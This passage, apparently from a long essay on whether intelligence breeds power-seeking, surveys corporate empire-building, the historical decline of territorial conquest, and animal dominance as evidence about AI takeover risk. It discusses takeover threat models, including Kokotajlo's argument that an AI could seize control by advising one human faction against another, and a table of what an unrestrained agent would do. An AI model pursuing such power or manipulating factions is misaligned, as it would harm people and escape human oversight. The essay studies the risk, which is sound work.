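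The 87 buyers had very high share prices. Jensen later argued that a high share price works like spare cash, because it lets managers keep buying after they have run out of good deals. Moeller and colleagues consider their results consistent with that, but they also found that shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar these buyers spent. Paying for a worthless company would lose only about a dollar for every dollar spent, so much of the loss probably came from investors deciding that the buyer itself was worth less than they had thought.

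### The quiet life

If the threat of a takeover stops managers from expanding their firms for the sake of size, they should expand more when the threat recedes. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers much harder by barring a buyer, for three to five years, from merging with its target or selling the target's assets without its board's consent.

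Each law covered firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law. Local economic conditions would affect both plants alike. The data covered American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995.

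Firms with protected managers hardly changed in overall size. They became less likely to close a plant in a given year, by about two percentage points from a base of 9%, but the rate at which they built or bought plants also fell, by one or two points from nearly 7%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the typical manager prefers a quiet life to the trouble of closing old plants and opening new ones. The one sign of empire-building was that head offices and other administrative sites took on roughly 10% more staff.

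Studies of mergers could easily miss these managers, because a manager who wants a quiet life makes few acquisitions. The result counts against the idea that most managers like size for its own sake. It fits better with the idea that managers seek growth for security, since a manager whom the law protects no longer needs to buy other firms to keep her job.

Some managers also worked hard to get that protection. Executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Lobbying for a law that keeps you in charge is power-seeking, even if you then use your power to avoid difficult decisions.

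### Overconfidence and ability

Managers may also make bad acquisitions because they expect them to turn out well. Warren Buffett compared such managers to princesses who are sure their kiss will turn a toad into a prince, and wrote that he had seen "many kisses but very few miracles". Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked for such managers among the chief executives of 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994.

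Researchers used executives' stock options to tell overconfidence from empire-building. A chief executive's pay and reputation already depend on the firm, so she can reduce her risk by cashing in her options once they are worth enough. Some executives held theirs until they were about to expire and usually lost money by doing so, which suggests that they believed in their companies. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than other executives'. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, theirs would be about 15%.

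Investors reacted worse to their deals, with share prices falling by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other executives' deals. The difference in acquisitions between the two groups was largest when the firm could pay without raising outside money. Jensen would also expect cash to have this effect, but Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives are reluctant to sell shares because they believe investors undervalue their firms. Spare cash can therefore lead to wasteful growth even when managers think they are serving the owners.

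More intelligent managers might waste less on expansion because they recognise bad deals, or waste more because they are better at persuading the board to approve them. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers from one firm to another and found that individual managers account for a significant part of the differences in how firms invest and borrow. But those differences in style may not reflect ability. The heads of large Swedish firms have higher test scores than the heads of small ones, but this doesn't show that they expanded wastefully, since a firm may be large because it is good at what it does. A direct test would compare managers' scores with the later profits of the businesses they bought. If Bostrom is right, more able managers should expand wastefully more often than less able ones where their pay depends on the firm's size, but not where it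 depends on profit.

### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace uses corporations to question the whole case for worrying about AI. She restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI", and most of it still seems to hold. Corporations pursue goals, because that makes them useful. Those goals, such as maximizing revenue, differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should end up controlling the future and leaving everyone else worse off. In reality they cause problems that people can more or less keep under control, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

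But a corporation depends on its employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Its members also want different things. Owners in Jensen's account use debt to limit the cash that managers control, and the managers who won lawsuits used company money to get rid of troublesome owners. A corporation therefore seldom pursues one goal as single-mindedly as Omohundro's chess robot would. Courts and competitors restrain it too.

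Grace anticipates this reply. If corporations are safe because they are made of people, or because they are not smart or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI has to say so and show that AI is different. She is right that capability and goals are not enough to make something take over. But the difference is not hard to show for an AI that could do its work without human staff. It is harder to say whether law and competition would restrain such an AI.

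Law restrains a company only where somebody stronger enforces it. The English East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, came to rule much of India before the British government took over in 1858. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company today, and neither would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons. Companies may look harmless partly because governments restrain them, which makes governments a stronger comparison than corporations. Governments are made of people too, yet some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions. None has ruled the whole world, but each has faced other governments with their own armies.

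## Have rich and capable states stopped conquering territory?

Rich and capable states have mostly stopped conquering territory. Since 1945 few states have tried to annex a whole country, and the richest have annexed very little. Unlike companies, states have no stronger authority above them to enforce rules, so their restraint seems to support the view that capable agents need not seek power. But they may have stopped because conquest began to do them more harm than good, or because they found easier ways to get what they wanted.

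Income and technology are the best available measures of a state's capability, though conquest can make a state rich. National IQ averages, which Patel uses to compare nations, are a worse measure. The best-known collection relies on small, unrepresentative samples for many countries and fills some gaps with scores from neighboring countries.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, but just over two years later he had captured its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, adds the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand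 European soldiers.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a huge region, even if the force knows little about the place and its own members are fighting each other. Cortés, for example, led an illegal expedition and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo argues that an AI might likewise take over without godlike technology, by advising one human faction against another.

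He guesses that the conquerors had more experience. The Portuguese had been capturing African ports for over a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He doesn't think the conquerors were unusually gifted, since one small corner of Europe is unlikely to have produced so many exceptional commanders at once.

Disease is a rival explanation for the Spanish conquests. Smallpox had already killed an Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico it probably arrived after Cortés had fought his way out of the capital, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo replies that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if disease had cut the local forces by 90%. His critics answer that a society that loses most of its people and leaders can no longer organize a defense, so a count of the survivors overstates its strength. Disease didn't help Albuquerque,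 but he took ports and left the inland empires alone.

Local allies may matter even more. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. This fits Patel's view that power comes from getting many people to work with you. It is less reassuring that Cortés, a stranger who didn't speak the language, gained that cooperation in two years. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

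### Empires that left each other's colonies alone

Europe's conquests peaked much later, when its leading states were industrializing. Nicholas Mulder's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* reports that imperial powers conquered 6 million square kilometers in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. Steamships and machine guns made expansion cheaper, and quinine protected soldiers from the malaria that had kept Europeans out of much of Africa.

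*Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) finds, however, that no European state conquered land from another's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914, although one count lists 18 wars within Europe in that period. Goettlich attributes this restraint mainly to law and ideology. Europeans believed that "civilized" peoples were entitled to secure borders, and they granted that status to each other but not to the peoples they conquered. They also all wanted to avoid colonial wars, because fighting among a few thousand settlers might encourage a revolt. When war broke out in 1914, a newspaper in British East Africa called for the African colonies to stay neutral.

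Fear of a strong opponent can't fully explain why these states held back from fighting each other outside Europe, since they did fight each other in Europe. Their restraint didn't help the people they colonized, which shows that a powerful agent can keep its agreements with its equals for a century while taking what it wants from everyone else.

### Fewer and smaller conquests

The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted territorial conquests since 1816 and published the results in 2017. The table gives their figures from *Outlawing war, it actually worked* in Gulf News. The last row is calculated from the yearly risk, assuming that the risk stays the same.

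| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | about 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Land taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| An average state's yearly risk of losing land to conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |
| Risk of losing land at least once in 75 years | 63% | 12% |

The average conquest also shrank, from roughly 95,000 square miles before 1928, about the size of the United Kingdom, to 22,000 since the war, about the size of Croatia.

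Hathaway and Shapiro credit the decline in conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states gave up the legal right to wage war except in self-defense. Their best evidence is that almost all the land states seized over the next 20 years went back to its earlier owners, including places seized well before the Second World War, such as Manchuria and Ethiopia. The main exception was the Soviet Union, which kept several of its gains.

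Mulder objects that the decline began before the pact. Treating 1816 to 1928 as a single period hides this. From March 1921 to April 1928, states took only about 2,850 square kilometers by force, an area the size of Rhode Island.

According to Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states ended violently. Few have ended that way since 1945, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, linked the marked decline in forced border changes to a growing belief that states shouldn't use force to move borders.

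Small-scale conquest has continued. Using more complete data, Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take parts of states were far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had realized. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area, usually one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hopes to avoid war. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war but have no general objection to taking land. His later book analyzes 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

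This supports the idea that states expand where it seems easy. But much of the land is worth very little, so its usefulness can't be the main reason to take it. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that many attempts begin with military officers who want to advance their careers. Such officers have something in common with managers who buy rival firms to get a raise.

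### Does conquest still pay?

The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that conquest is less profitable in a modern economy. A conqueror can seize a mine, but engineers may leave, foreign investors may withdraw, and a factory may be useless without parts from other countries. Peter Liberman, however, had studied occupied industrial societies, including western Europe under the Nazis, in a 1996 book. He found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal because most people kept working and obeyed them.

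The disagreement is about how much production survives an occupation. Suppose a region produces $100 billion a year before it is conquered, the conqueror can take 30% of what it produces under occupation, and the occupation costs $15 billion a year. If output falls to $40 billion, the conqueror takes $12 billion and has a net loss of $3 billion a year. If output falls only to $80 billion, it takes $24 billion and has a net gain of $9 billion. Liberman's cases show that an occupation can be profitable, though they predate today's supply chains.

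States whose wealth comes from land should have more reason to fight for it. PoliSciData summarizes a study that measured states' economic dependence on land over 200 years. In 160 statistical models, land-dependent states consistently competed more for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. The share of such states has fallen, which could explain part of the decline in large conquests. A state that is rich from oil might therefore compete more for territory than one that is rich from software.

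Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development makes states less interested in their neighbors' land but better able to send forces far away to influence what other governments do. In 2011 he and Dominic Rohner extended the argument to empires, proposing that rich states stopped expanding because empire became a poor investment. In their account, a new technology makes expansion cheap for a while, but then the conquered acquire it too, soldiers become more expensive, and land and minerals lose value compared with what people can produce at home.

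Trade may reduce the need for conquest, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. The First World War broke out after decades of rapid growth in trade, and trade didn't regain its 1917 share of world output until 1972. Mulder still thinks trade matters, because conquest gained appeal after a boom ended in 1873 and returned when the world economy broke down in the 1930s. Hathaway and Shapiro think that refusing to recognize conquest also encourages trade, because buying a country's oil is more attractive than stealing its oil fields if other states will never recognize the theft.

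### Bombs, rules and resistance

Nuclear weapons explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't try to conquer each other. The National Interest's *The Death of Conquest* argues that they competed through proxies instead, in places like Vietnam. But many weak states have survived without nuclear weapons or an ally that would use them. The weapons can also protect a conqueror. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but no coalition has tried to drive Russia out of Ukraine. Fazal notes that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons.

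Fazal puts more weight on the norm against conquest. She says some states obey it because they want no more land, some because they fear punishment, some because they value stability, and others because conquest has become unthinkable to them. It is hard to tell from a state's behavior which reason applies. Woodrow Wilson championed the norm after the United States had finished expanding across North America, so obeying it took little self-denial.

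Resistance can also make conquest more trouble than it is worth. About half of the states that lost their independence through violence after 1816 later regained it, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. Few occupations achieve their political aims in the long run. Resistance helps explain why Europe's empires broke up, but it can deter only an attacker who expects it, and Vladimir Putin seems to have badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight.

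### Ukraine, Greenland and Venezuela

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has a much lower income per head than the United States and depends heavily on oil and gas, so its behavior is consistent with the idea that conquest appeals more to states that get their wealth from land and natural resources. But Putin has said that Ukraine is "not even a state", and his wish to restore Russia's former greatness may have mattered more than any economic calculation.

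American claims are harder to reconcile with the idea that wealth ends a state's desire for territory. Donald Trump has threatened to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal, as Goettlich notes. Threats are weaker evidence than invasions, because they take little effort and may be bargaining moves. In January 2026, though, the United States bombed Venezuela, and local authorities said at least 80 people died. American forces had already attacked more than 30 boats that they accused of carrying drugs. An opinion piece in The Greek Courier (2026) argued that drug trafficking isn't an armed attack, so self-defense couldn't justify the bombing.

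Some scholars think the norm against conquest is weakening. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls it a crumbling pillar of the international order. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, write of a "catastrophic collapse" of the norms against using force. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) also sees extraordinary danger, but adds that the postwar order left much of the world underrepresented and that a fairer one could replace it.

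Goettlich expects states to change how they apply the rule rather than abandon it. The result could resemble the nineteenth century, when great powers respected each other's possessions but ignored the rights of smaller countries.

The next few years may help show which explanation is better. If the norm against conquest was the main restraint, states should try to take large, populated territories more often as it declines, even where the risk of war hasn't changed. If Altman is right that states mostly fear war, they should keep taking small, unguarded places and leave large, populated ones alone.

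### Bases, sanctions and chips

A century ago, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land. The inhabited overseas territories of the United States are together smaller than Connecticut, yet the United States keeps hundreds of military bases in other countries and leads alliances in Europe and Asia. It can also cut foreign banks off from dollar payments. Since 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, including some that foreign companies make with American technology.

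States have long sought influence over places they did not rule. In 1824 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, said newly independent Latin America was "free, and if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". According to Goettlich, free trade made such influence more attractive than direct rule, though Britain later took control of Egypt. Mulder sees a similar pattern in the 1920s, when great powers began giving some territories independence in return for stability and continued economic influence.

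Powerful states still used force to replace foreign governments. In 1956 the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and installed a friendlier government, but claimed no Hungarian land. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not change either country's borders. Fazal still counts those two occupations as violent state deaths.

A state might prefer leasing territory to conquering it because leasing can cost less. In a made-up example, a navy wants to use a harbor on a foreign island. Leasing the harbor costs $500 million a year, while annexing the island would cost $3 billion a year for police, schools and a garrison. A government that signs the lease wants the harbor just as much as one that invades.

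But a lease gives a state less control than a colony does. In 2003 Turkey, an American ally with American forces on its soil, refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. The United States would not have needed permission if Turkey had been its colony. Rich states have therefore given up some power over other countries in exchange for a much smaller burden, as we would expect if they want power mainly as a means to other ends.

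Japan is a better example for the sceptics. It has long had the technology to build nuclear weapons but hasn't built them, and for decades it spent only about 1% of its national income on its armed forces. But it may have been content with less power because the United States protected it.

### If nobody could resist

The explanations for the decline of conquest differ in what they imply about an agent that faces neither resistance nor deterrence.

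| Why states conquer less | What such an agent would do if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Modern economies are hard to loot | Leave people in charge if it needs their willing work, but take land, energy and minerals if it can use them without people |
| Trade is cheaper than conquest | Trade only while buying takes less than seizing, which may no longer be true if nobody fights back |
| Nuclear weapons deter attack | Expand, since this restraint is gone |
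| Norms forbid conquest | Hold back only if it cares about the rule itself and thinks the rule protects its possible victims |
| Occupied peoples resist | Expand, since occupation would be easy |

Only the norm against conquest offers much protection here, and only if the agent has truly adopted it. The economic reasons not to conquer could still restrain an agent that wants what people freely make for each other, such as new ideas, but they would do little to restrain one that wants raw materials.

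The United States came closer to this position than any other modern state. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. It didn't try to conquer the world, and it gave the Philippines independence in 1946, though it kept bases there. This is fair evidence for the sceptics. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs as late as 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. Conquest would also have required soldiers, and Americans wanted theirs home. Some of the soldiers protested overseas in early 1946 to demand their return.

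## Do more intelligent species dominate others?

Intelligence seems to help animals survive in unfamiliar places, but only one living species has gained control over much of the planet. Animals have no treaties or courts, so they come closer than states to showing how the strong treat the weak when nobody enforces rules. Dominance can mean rank within a species, as when one baboon makes another give up a fig, or one species' control over the environment and other creatures' lives.

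Rank within a species and control over other species don't have to go together. Hens have strict pecking orders but no control over foxes. Many hunter-gatherers mock or shun anyone in the band who tries to give orders, yet some of these bands have hunted elephants with spears. Zador and LeCun's examples are about rank, whereas the fear that an AI might treat people as people treat other animals is about control over other species.

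### Rank within a species

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They note that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

Field biologists have found that female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka show little sign of ranking one another. Female African savanna elephants, which are probably about as clever, have ranks based mostly on age. One likely reason is that food and water are scarcer on the savanna, so elephants gain more by getting to them first. Male elephants go through periods called musth, when their testosterone rises sharply. Even larger males often give way to a male in musth.

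Bonobos don't fit the testosterone explanation. They are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and their brains are only slightly smaller than chimpanzees'. Male chimpanzees outrank nearly all the females in their group. Female bonobos have less testosterone than males but often outrank them, mainly by joining forces against them. Two ape species of similar intelligence can have very different hierarchies. That supports LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't determine the desire for rank, but it also means testosterone is only part of the explanation.

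Living in groups may matter more than intelligence. Baboons have much steeper hierarchies than orangutans, which do better on most tests of reasoning. This fits LeCun's more recent view that the urge to dominate comes from social life. Wolves are a weaker example than their reputation suggests, because a wild pack is usually two parents and their young, and its "alphas" are just the parents. The famous fights for the top rank were among captive wolves that people had put together.

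The elephants also fit Bostrom's view, since the females compete for rank where rank is worth more. But natural selection can produce this pattern without any elephant working out that rank is useful. A hierarchy shows how useful rank was to an animal's ancestors, but it is little evidence of whether a cleverer animal is more likely to notice that power would be useful.

Comparing animals of the same species addresses that question more directly, but the results conflict. Wild great tits that are good at solving a puzzle to get food tend to compete poorly for a place at a feeder, but among captive starlings, the faster learners tended to rank higher. It is also hard to tell whether ability affects rank or rank affects ability. A bird that others keep chasing away has more reason to try new ways of feeding, so low rank could make it inventive.

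### Which species is on top?

Which species is most successful depends on how success is measured. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the mass of carbon in every major group of living things. They used carbon because it doesn't depend on how much water an organism contains. According to *The Woody Planet*, the total is about 550 gigatons, of which plants make up about 450 and animals, including humans, about 2.

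Humans contain about 0.06 gigatons of carbon, according to figures from Bar-On and colleagues quoted in Kull's *Statistics to open your eyes* (2019). Termites contain almost as much, at 0.05 gigatons, according to the Weizmann Institute's *In a New Biomass Census, Trees Rule the Planet*. But humans outweigh all wild mammals, at 0.007 gigatons, by more than eight to one, and their livestock weigh more still.

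According to *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every person, but they contain only 12 megatons of carbon, a fifth as much as humanity. Mites and springtails, tiny wingless relatives of insects, are far more numerous than ants. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023) that these animals make up about 95% of the roughly 10¹⁹ arthropods in the world's soil.

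| Measure | Who leads | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of carbon | Plants; among animals, arthropods | About 0.01% of the total |
| Numbers | Microbes | About 8 billion |
| Geographic range | Microbes, which live even in deep rock and on the sea floor | Every continent, but hardly any of the ocean |
| Changes to habitats | Microbes, which first filled the air with oxygen | Farms, cities, dams and a warming climate, mostly within a few centuries |

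These comparisons are a little unfair to humans, because humans are one species and there are more than 12,000 known species of ants. The table also counts large effects as power. The microbes that produced the oxygen had very little power, because they could not have done anything else. People can drain a marsh, flood it again or build an airport on it. Humans are far ahead of every other species in this ability to choose what effect they have, although no census measures it.

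Grace writes that elephants don't obviously have more control than gnats over the environment. That seems to understate the influence of elephants, which push over trees, dig for water and can turn woodland into grassland. But most of this comes from their strength rather than their intelligence.

Brain size is more clearly linked to range, at least in birds. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared more than 1,200 species and found that those with larger brains for their size tended to live where conditions vary more. Larger brains may have evolved after birds moved to such places, or birds that already had large brains may have coped better there. Research by Fristoe and Botero, as described by Birding Wire, supports the second explanation. They found that large brains often evolved in stable habitats, and that larger-brained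 birds were better at colonizing unpredictable ones.

### Do brains help in new places?

People have released animals in thousands of places outside their native ranges. Some of these populations lasted and others died out, so biologists can check whether species with larger brains survived more often. The animals didn't choose where to go, although the people who released them may have picked species likely to survive.

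Larger animals have larger brains, so researchers compare a species' brain with the brain they would expect for its body. They fit the line

log(brain mass) = *a* + *b* × log(body mass)

and measure how far each species lies above or below it. In mammals *b* is about two-thirds, so a species eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. If a typical 1-kilogram mammal in some group has a 10-gram brain, an 8-kilogram one should have a 40-gram brain. One with 50 grams has a brain 25% larger than expected.

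*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 446 introductions of mammals, of which 343 succeeded. Species with larger brains for their size succeeded more often, and this held when the researchers allowed for how many animals people released and how many kinds of habitat the species used. Absolute brain size made no difference. The result agrees with what Sol and others found in birds in 2005, but it is not overwhelming, because chance would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time if brain size didn't matter.

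Reptiles and amphibians show a similar pattern, except in Australasia. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) covers 561 introductions of 72 species. Larger-brained species succeeded more often in six of the world's seven regions, though in three of those six the link was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In two of those three, almost every introduction succeeded. In Australasia, smaller-brained species succeeded more often. *Smart Moves* suggests that food may be so scarce there that a large brain uses more energy than it is worth.

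Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that the ecologist John Drake (2007) found no such link in fish. Across 133 introductions of 17 species, relative brain size had no effect on whether the fish established themselves. The University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species* reports that parental care did help. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young were more likely to establish themselves, while fish that produce more offspring were less likely to.

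The link also disappears within some groups of clever birds. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* finds no evidence that bigger-brained parrots are more likely to start breeding populations in the United States. A review, *How to behave when marooned*, reports that brain size doesn't predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens colonize islands. The narrow range of brain sizes within each group could explain both results, since nearly all parrots and crows have large brains for birds.

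Brain size may also be a poor measure of intelligence. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) instead uses the number of times ornithologists had reported a species eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. It covers 247 species and more than 12,000 introductions. Inventive species established themselves more often, and only the number of birds released had a larger effect. Using new techniques helped more than eating new foods.

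But among the 144 species with brain data, inventiveness and brain size were unrelated (*r* = -.05). If inventiveness is the better measure, the studies of brain size may have missed much of the benefit of intelligence, or found a benefit that comes from something else. Amiel and colleagues similarly suggest that larger brains might give reptiles sharper senses or better coordination. Counts of inventions are also flawed, because birdwatchers report more new behavior in birds they see often.

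All these studies are about survival, which falls far short of dominance. A few hundred parakeets in a city park count as a success in them. Some of the most destructive invasive species don't have remarkable brains. Rabbits stripped the vegetation from large parts of Australia, and cane toads have poisoned many of its predators.

### When a large brain is a burden

Brains use a lot of energy. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* that the brain makes up about 2% of an adult human's body mass but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy. They also cite an experiment in which guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones.

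Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 species of mammals. Those with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Species that breed slowly take longer to recover from losses, so they are at greater risk of extinction. Suppose hunters kill 5% of a population each year. Rats would easily replace those losses, but a population of apes that can grow by only 3% a year would shrink by about 2% a year, leaving 36% of the apes after 50 years.

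The researchers found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk in mammals as a whole, so any benefit of intelligence was too small to detect. In primates, larger brains were associated with higher risk even after the researchers accounted for breeding speed. "Today, larger brains have become a burden for mammals," Gonzalez-Voyer told Inside Science.

In the past, however, the mammals that survived tended to have larger brains for their size than those that died out. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compares 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when many of the largest mammals disappeared. For their size, the living species have brains 53% larger on average than the extinct ones in the same broad groups, such as carnivores or primates. The gap shrinks to 14% after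 a fuller correction for how closely the species are related. For example, the large-brained elephants survived, while the American mastodon, which had a relatively small brain, died out.

UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that larger brains protected most carnivores from extinction over the past 40 million years. But according to Stanford, the biologist Eric Abelson found that among mammals alive today, species with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered.

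Abelson attributes the reversal to humans. A clever animal can learn to avoid hunters with spears, but it can do little when people replace its forest with a plantation. The earlier extinctions may also have contributed, by removing many large, small-brained species that would otherwise be endangered today. Being cleverer than most other animals gives a species little protection against a far more powerful one.

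### Why humans?

Humans are the one clear case of an intelligent species that controls many others, but brain size alone can't explain when this happened. Humans already had brains about as large as today's some 300,000 years ago, but they spread across most of the world only in the last 60,000 years or so and began farming about 12,000 years ago. Neanderthals also had brains as large as ours, but they died out.

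The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that culture explains how humans spread to so many habitats. People may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody could work out alone everything needed to live in even one habitat. They learn most of it from others, often without knowing why it works, and each generation adds a little. In the 1840s, for example, ice trapped the British explorer John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had long known how to hunt seals and build snow houses. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit but had not learned how to live there.

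Grace largely agrees, though she grants that "intellect surely helps". Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. He has argued that humans succeeded because they can work out cause and effect, and so can outwit prey protected only by instinct, and that language and cooperation add to this advantage. On this question he is closer than Grace to those who worry about AI.

The obvious reply to Boyd and his colleagues is that only an intelligent species could have accumulated so much culture. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to crack nuts and fish for termites, but their techniques have hardly built up over the generations. A simple made-up model shows how much could depend on a modest difference in learning. Suppose each generation keeps a share *p* of the techniques it inherits and invents *a* new ones. The number of techniques, *K*, stops growing when the losses equal the inventions, so that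 *K* = *pK* + *a*, or

*K* = *a*/(1 − *p*).

A species that invents 10 techniques per generation and keeps 50% of what it inherits ends up with 20. Keeping 90% raises the total to 100, and keeping 99% raises it to 1,000, while doubling its inventiveness only doubles the total. On this model, learning accurately from others matters far more than individual genius, as Boyd and his colleagues would expect. But accurate learning takes intelligence too, because a learner often has to understand what the toolmaker is trying to do. Two-year-old children do about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space and quantity, but much better at copying a solution they have seen. So the ability that mattered most may be narrower than general intelligence.

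Human dominance is a single case, so it can't show which trait was decisive. Humans have large brains, but they also have language, skilled hands, fire, long childhoods and an unusual willingness to cooperate with strangers. History would look the same whichever of these had been essential. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours but no hands, and dolphins can't light a fire. There is also a selection effect, because only a species with a rich culture can write about why it came to dominate, so the writers would always belong to a dominant species.

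The human case shows that a species can go from being one large mammal among many to dominating most of the others without a great change in its brain. Someone who had watched humans for their first 200,000 years would have had little reason to expect that dominance.

### Living alongside a stronger species

Some people find it reassuring that one species rarely sets out to destroy another. They argue that species with conflicting interests mostly coexist in one of three ways. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because fighting would take more trouble than moving away. Most ignore each other. People could wipe out many species if they made it a priority, but they care more about other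 things.

On this view, an AI with goals unlike ours would probably also cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also to get what it wanted without conflict, for instance by finding its own source of energy.

Few of the species that people have wiped out were ones they wanted to get rid of. Hunters killed mammoths for meat, and sailors' ships carried rats to remote islands, where the rats ate birds' eggs. The total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by 85% since a wave of extinctions began about 50,000 years ago, and hunting has cut that of sea mammals by about 80%, according to Mongabay's *biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018). Scientists still disagree about how much of the early losses on land was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate.

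Counting the species that coexist with humans also makes the human record look better than it is. Humans rarely encounter most deep-sea species, so the survival of those species shows little about how humans treat animals living on land that humans want. Large land mammals are a better guide than plankton to how a species fares when it depends on the same land, water and energy as a much stronger one.

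Being useful to a stronger species helps a species survive, but doesn't let it decide how it lives. The world's livestock weigh about 14 times as much as its wild mammals, and chickens are the most numerous birds. Most chickens live in sheds, and people decide when they breed and die. Bees do better, because they pollinate crops while flying where they like and no machine yet does the job as well. Like any useful species, they are safe only as long as the stronger species can't easily replace them.

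The best evidence for the hopeful view may be the survival of pests. Rats have survived centuries of traps and poison, and cockroaches do well in cities. Both are much less intelligent than the people trying to kill them, but they breed quickly, hide easily and live on what people throw away. Humans, by contrast, breed about as slowly as elephants and need a great deal of farmland.

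## The most gifted people and the limits of the human range

If intelligence brings power, or a wish for it, the effect should be easy to see in the cleverest people. Most studies of test scores and careers include very few of them, but two American projects identified such people as children and followed them for decades. Most became successful professionals and a few became very influential, but many told researchers that they cared more about their families than their careers. How much we can learn from their lives about minds cleverer than any human depends on how wide the range of human intelligence is.

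### Terman's children

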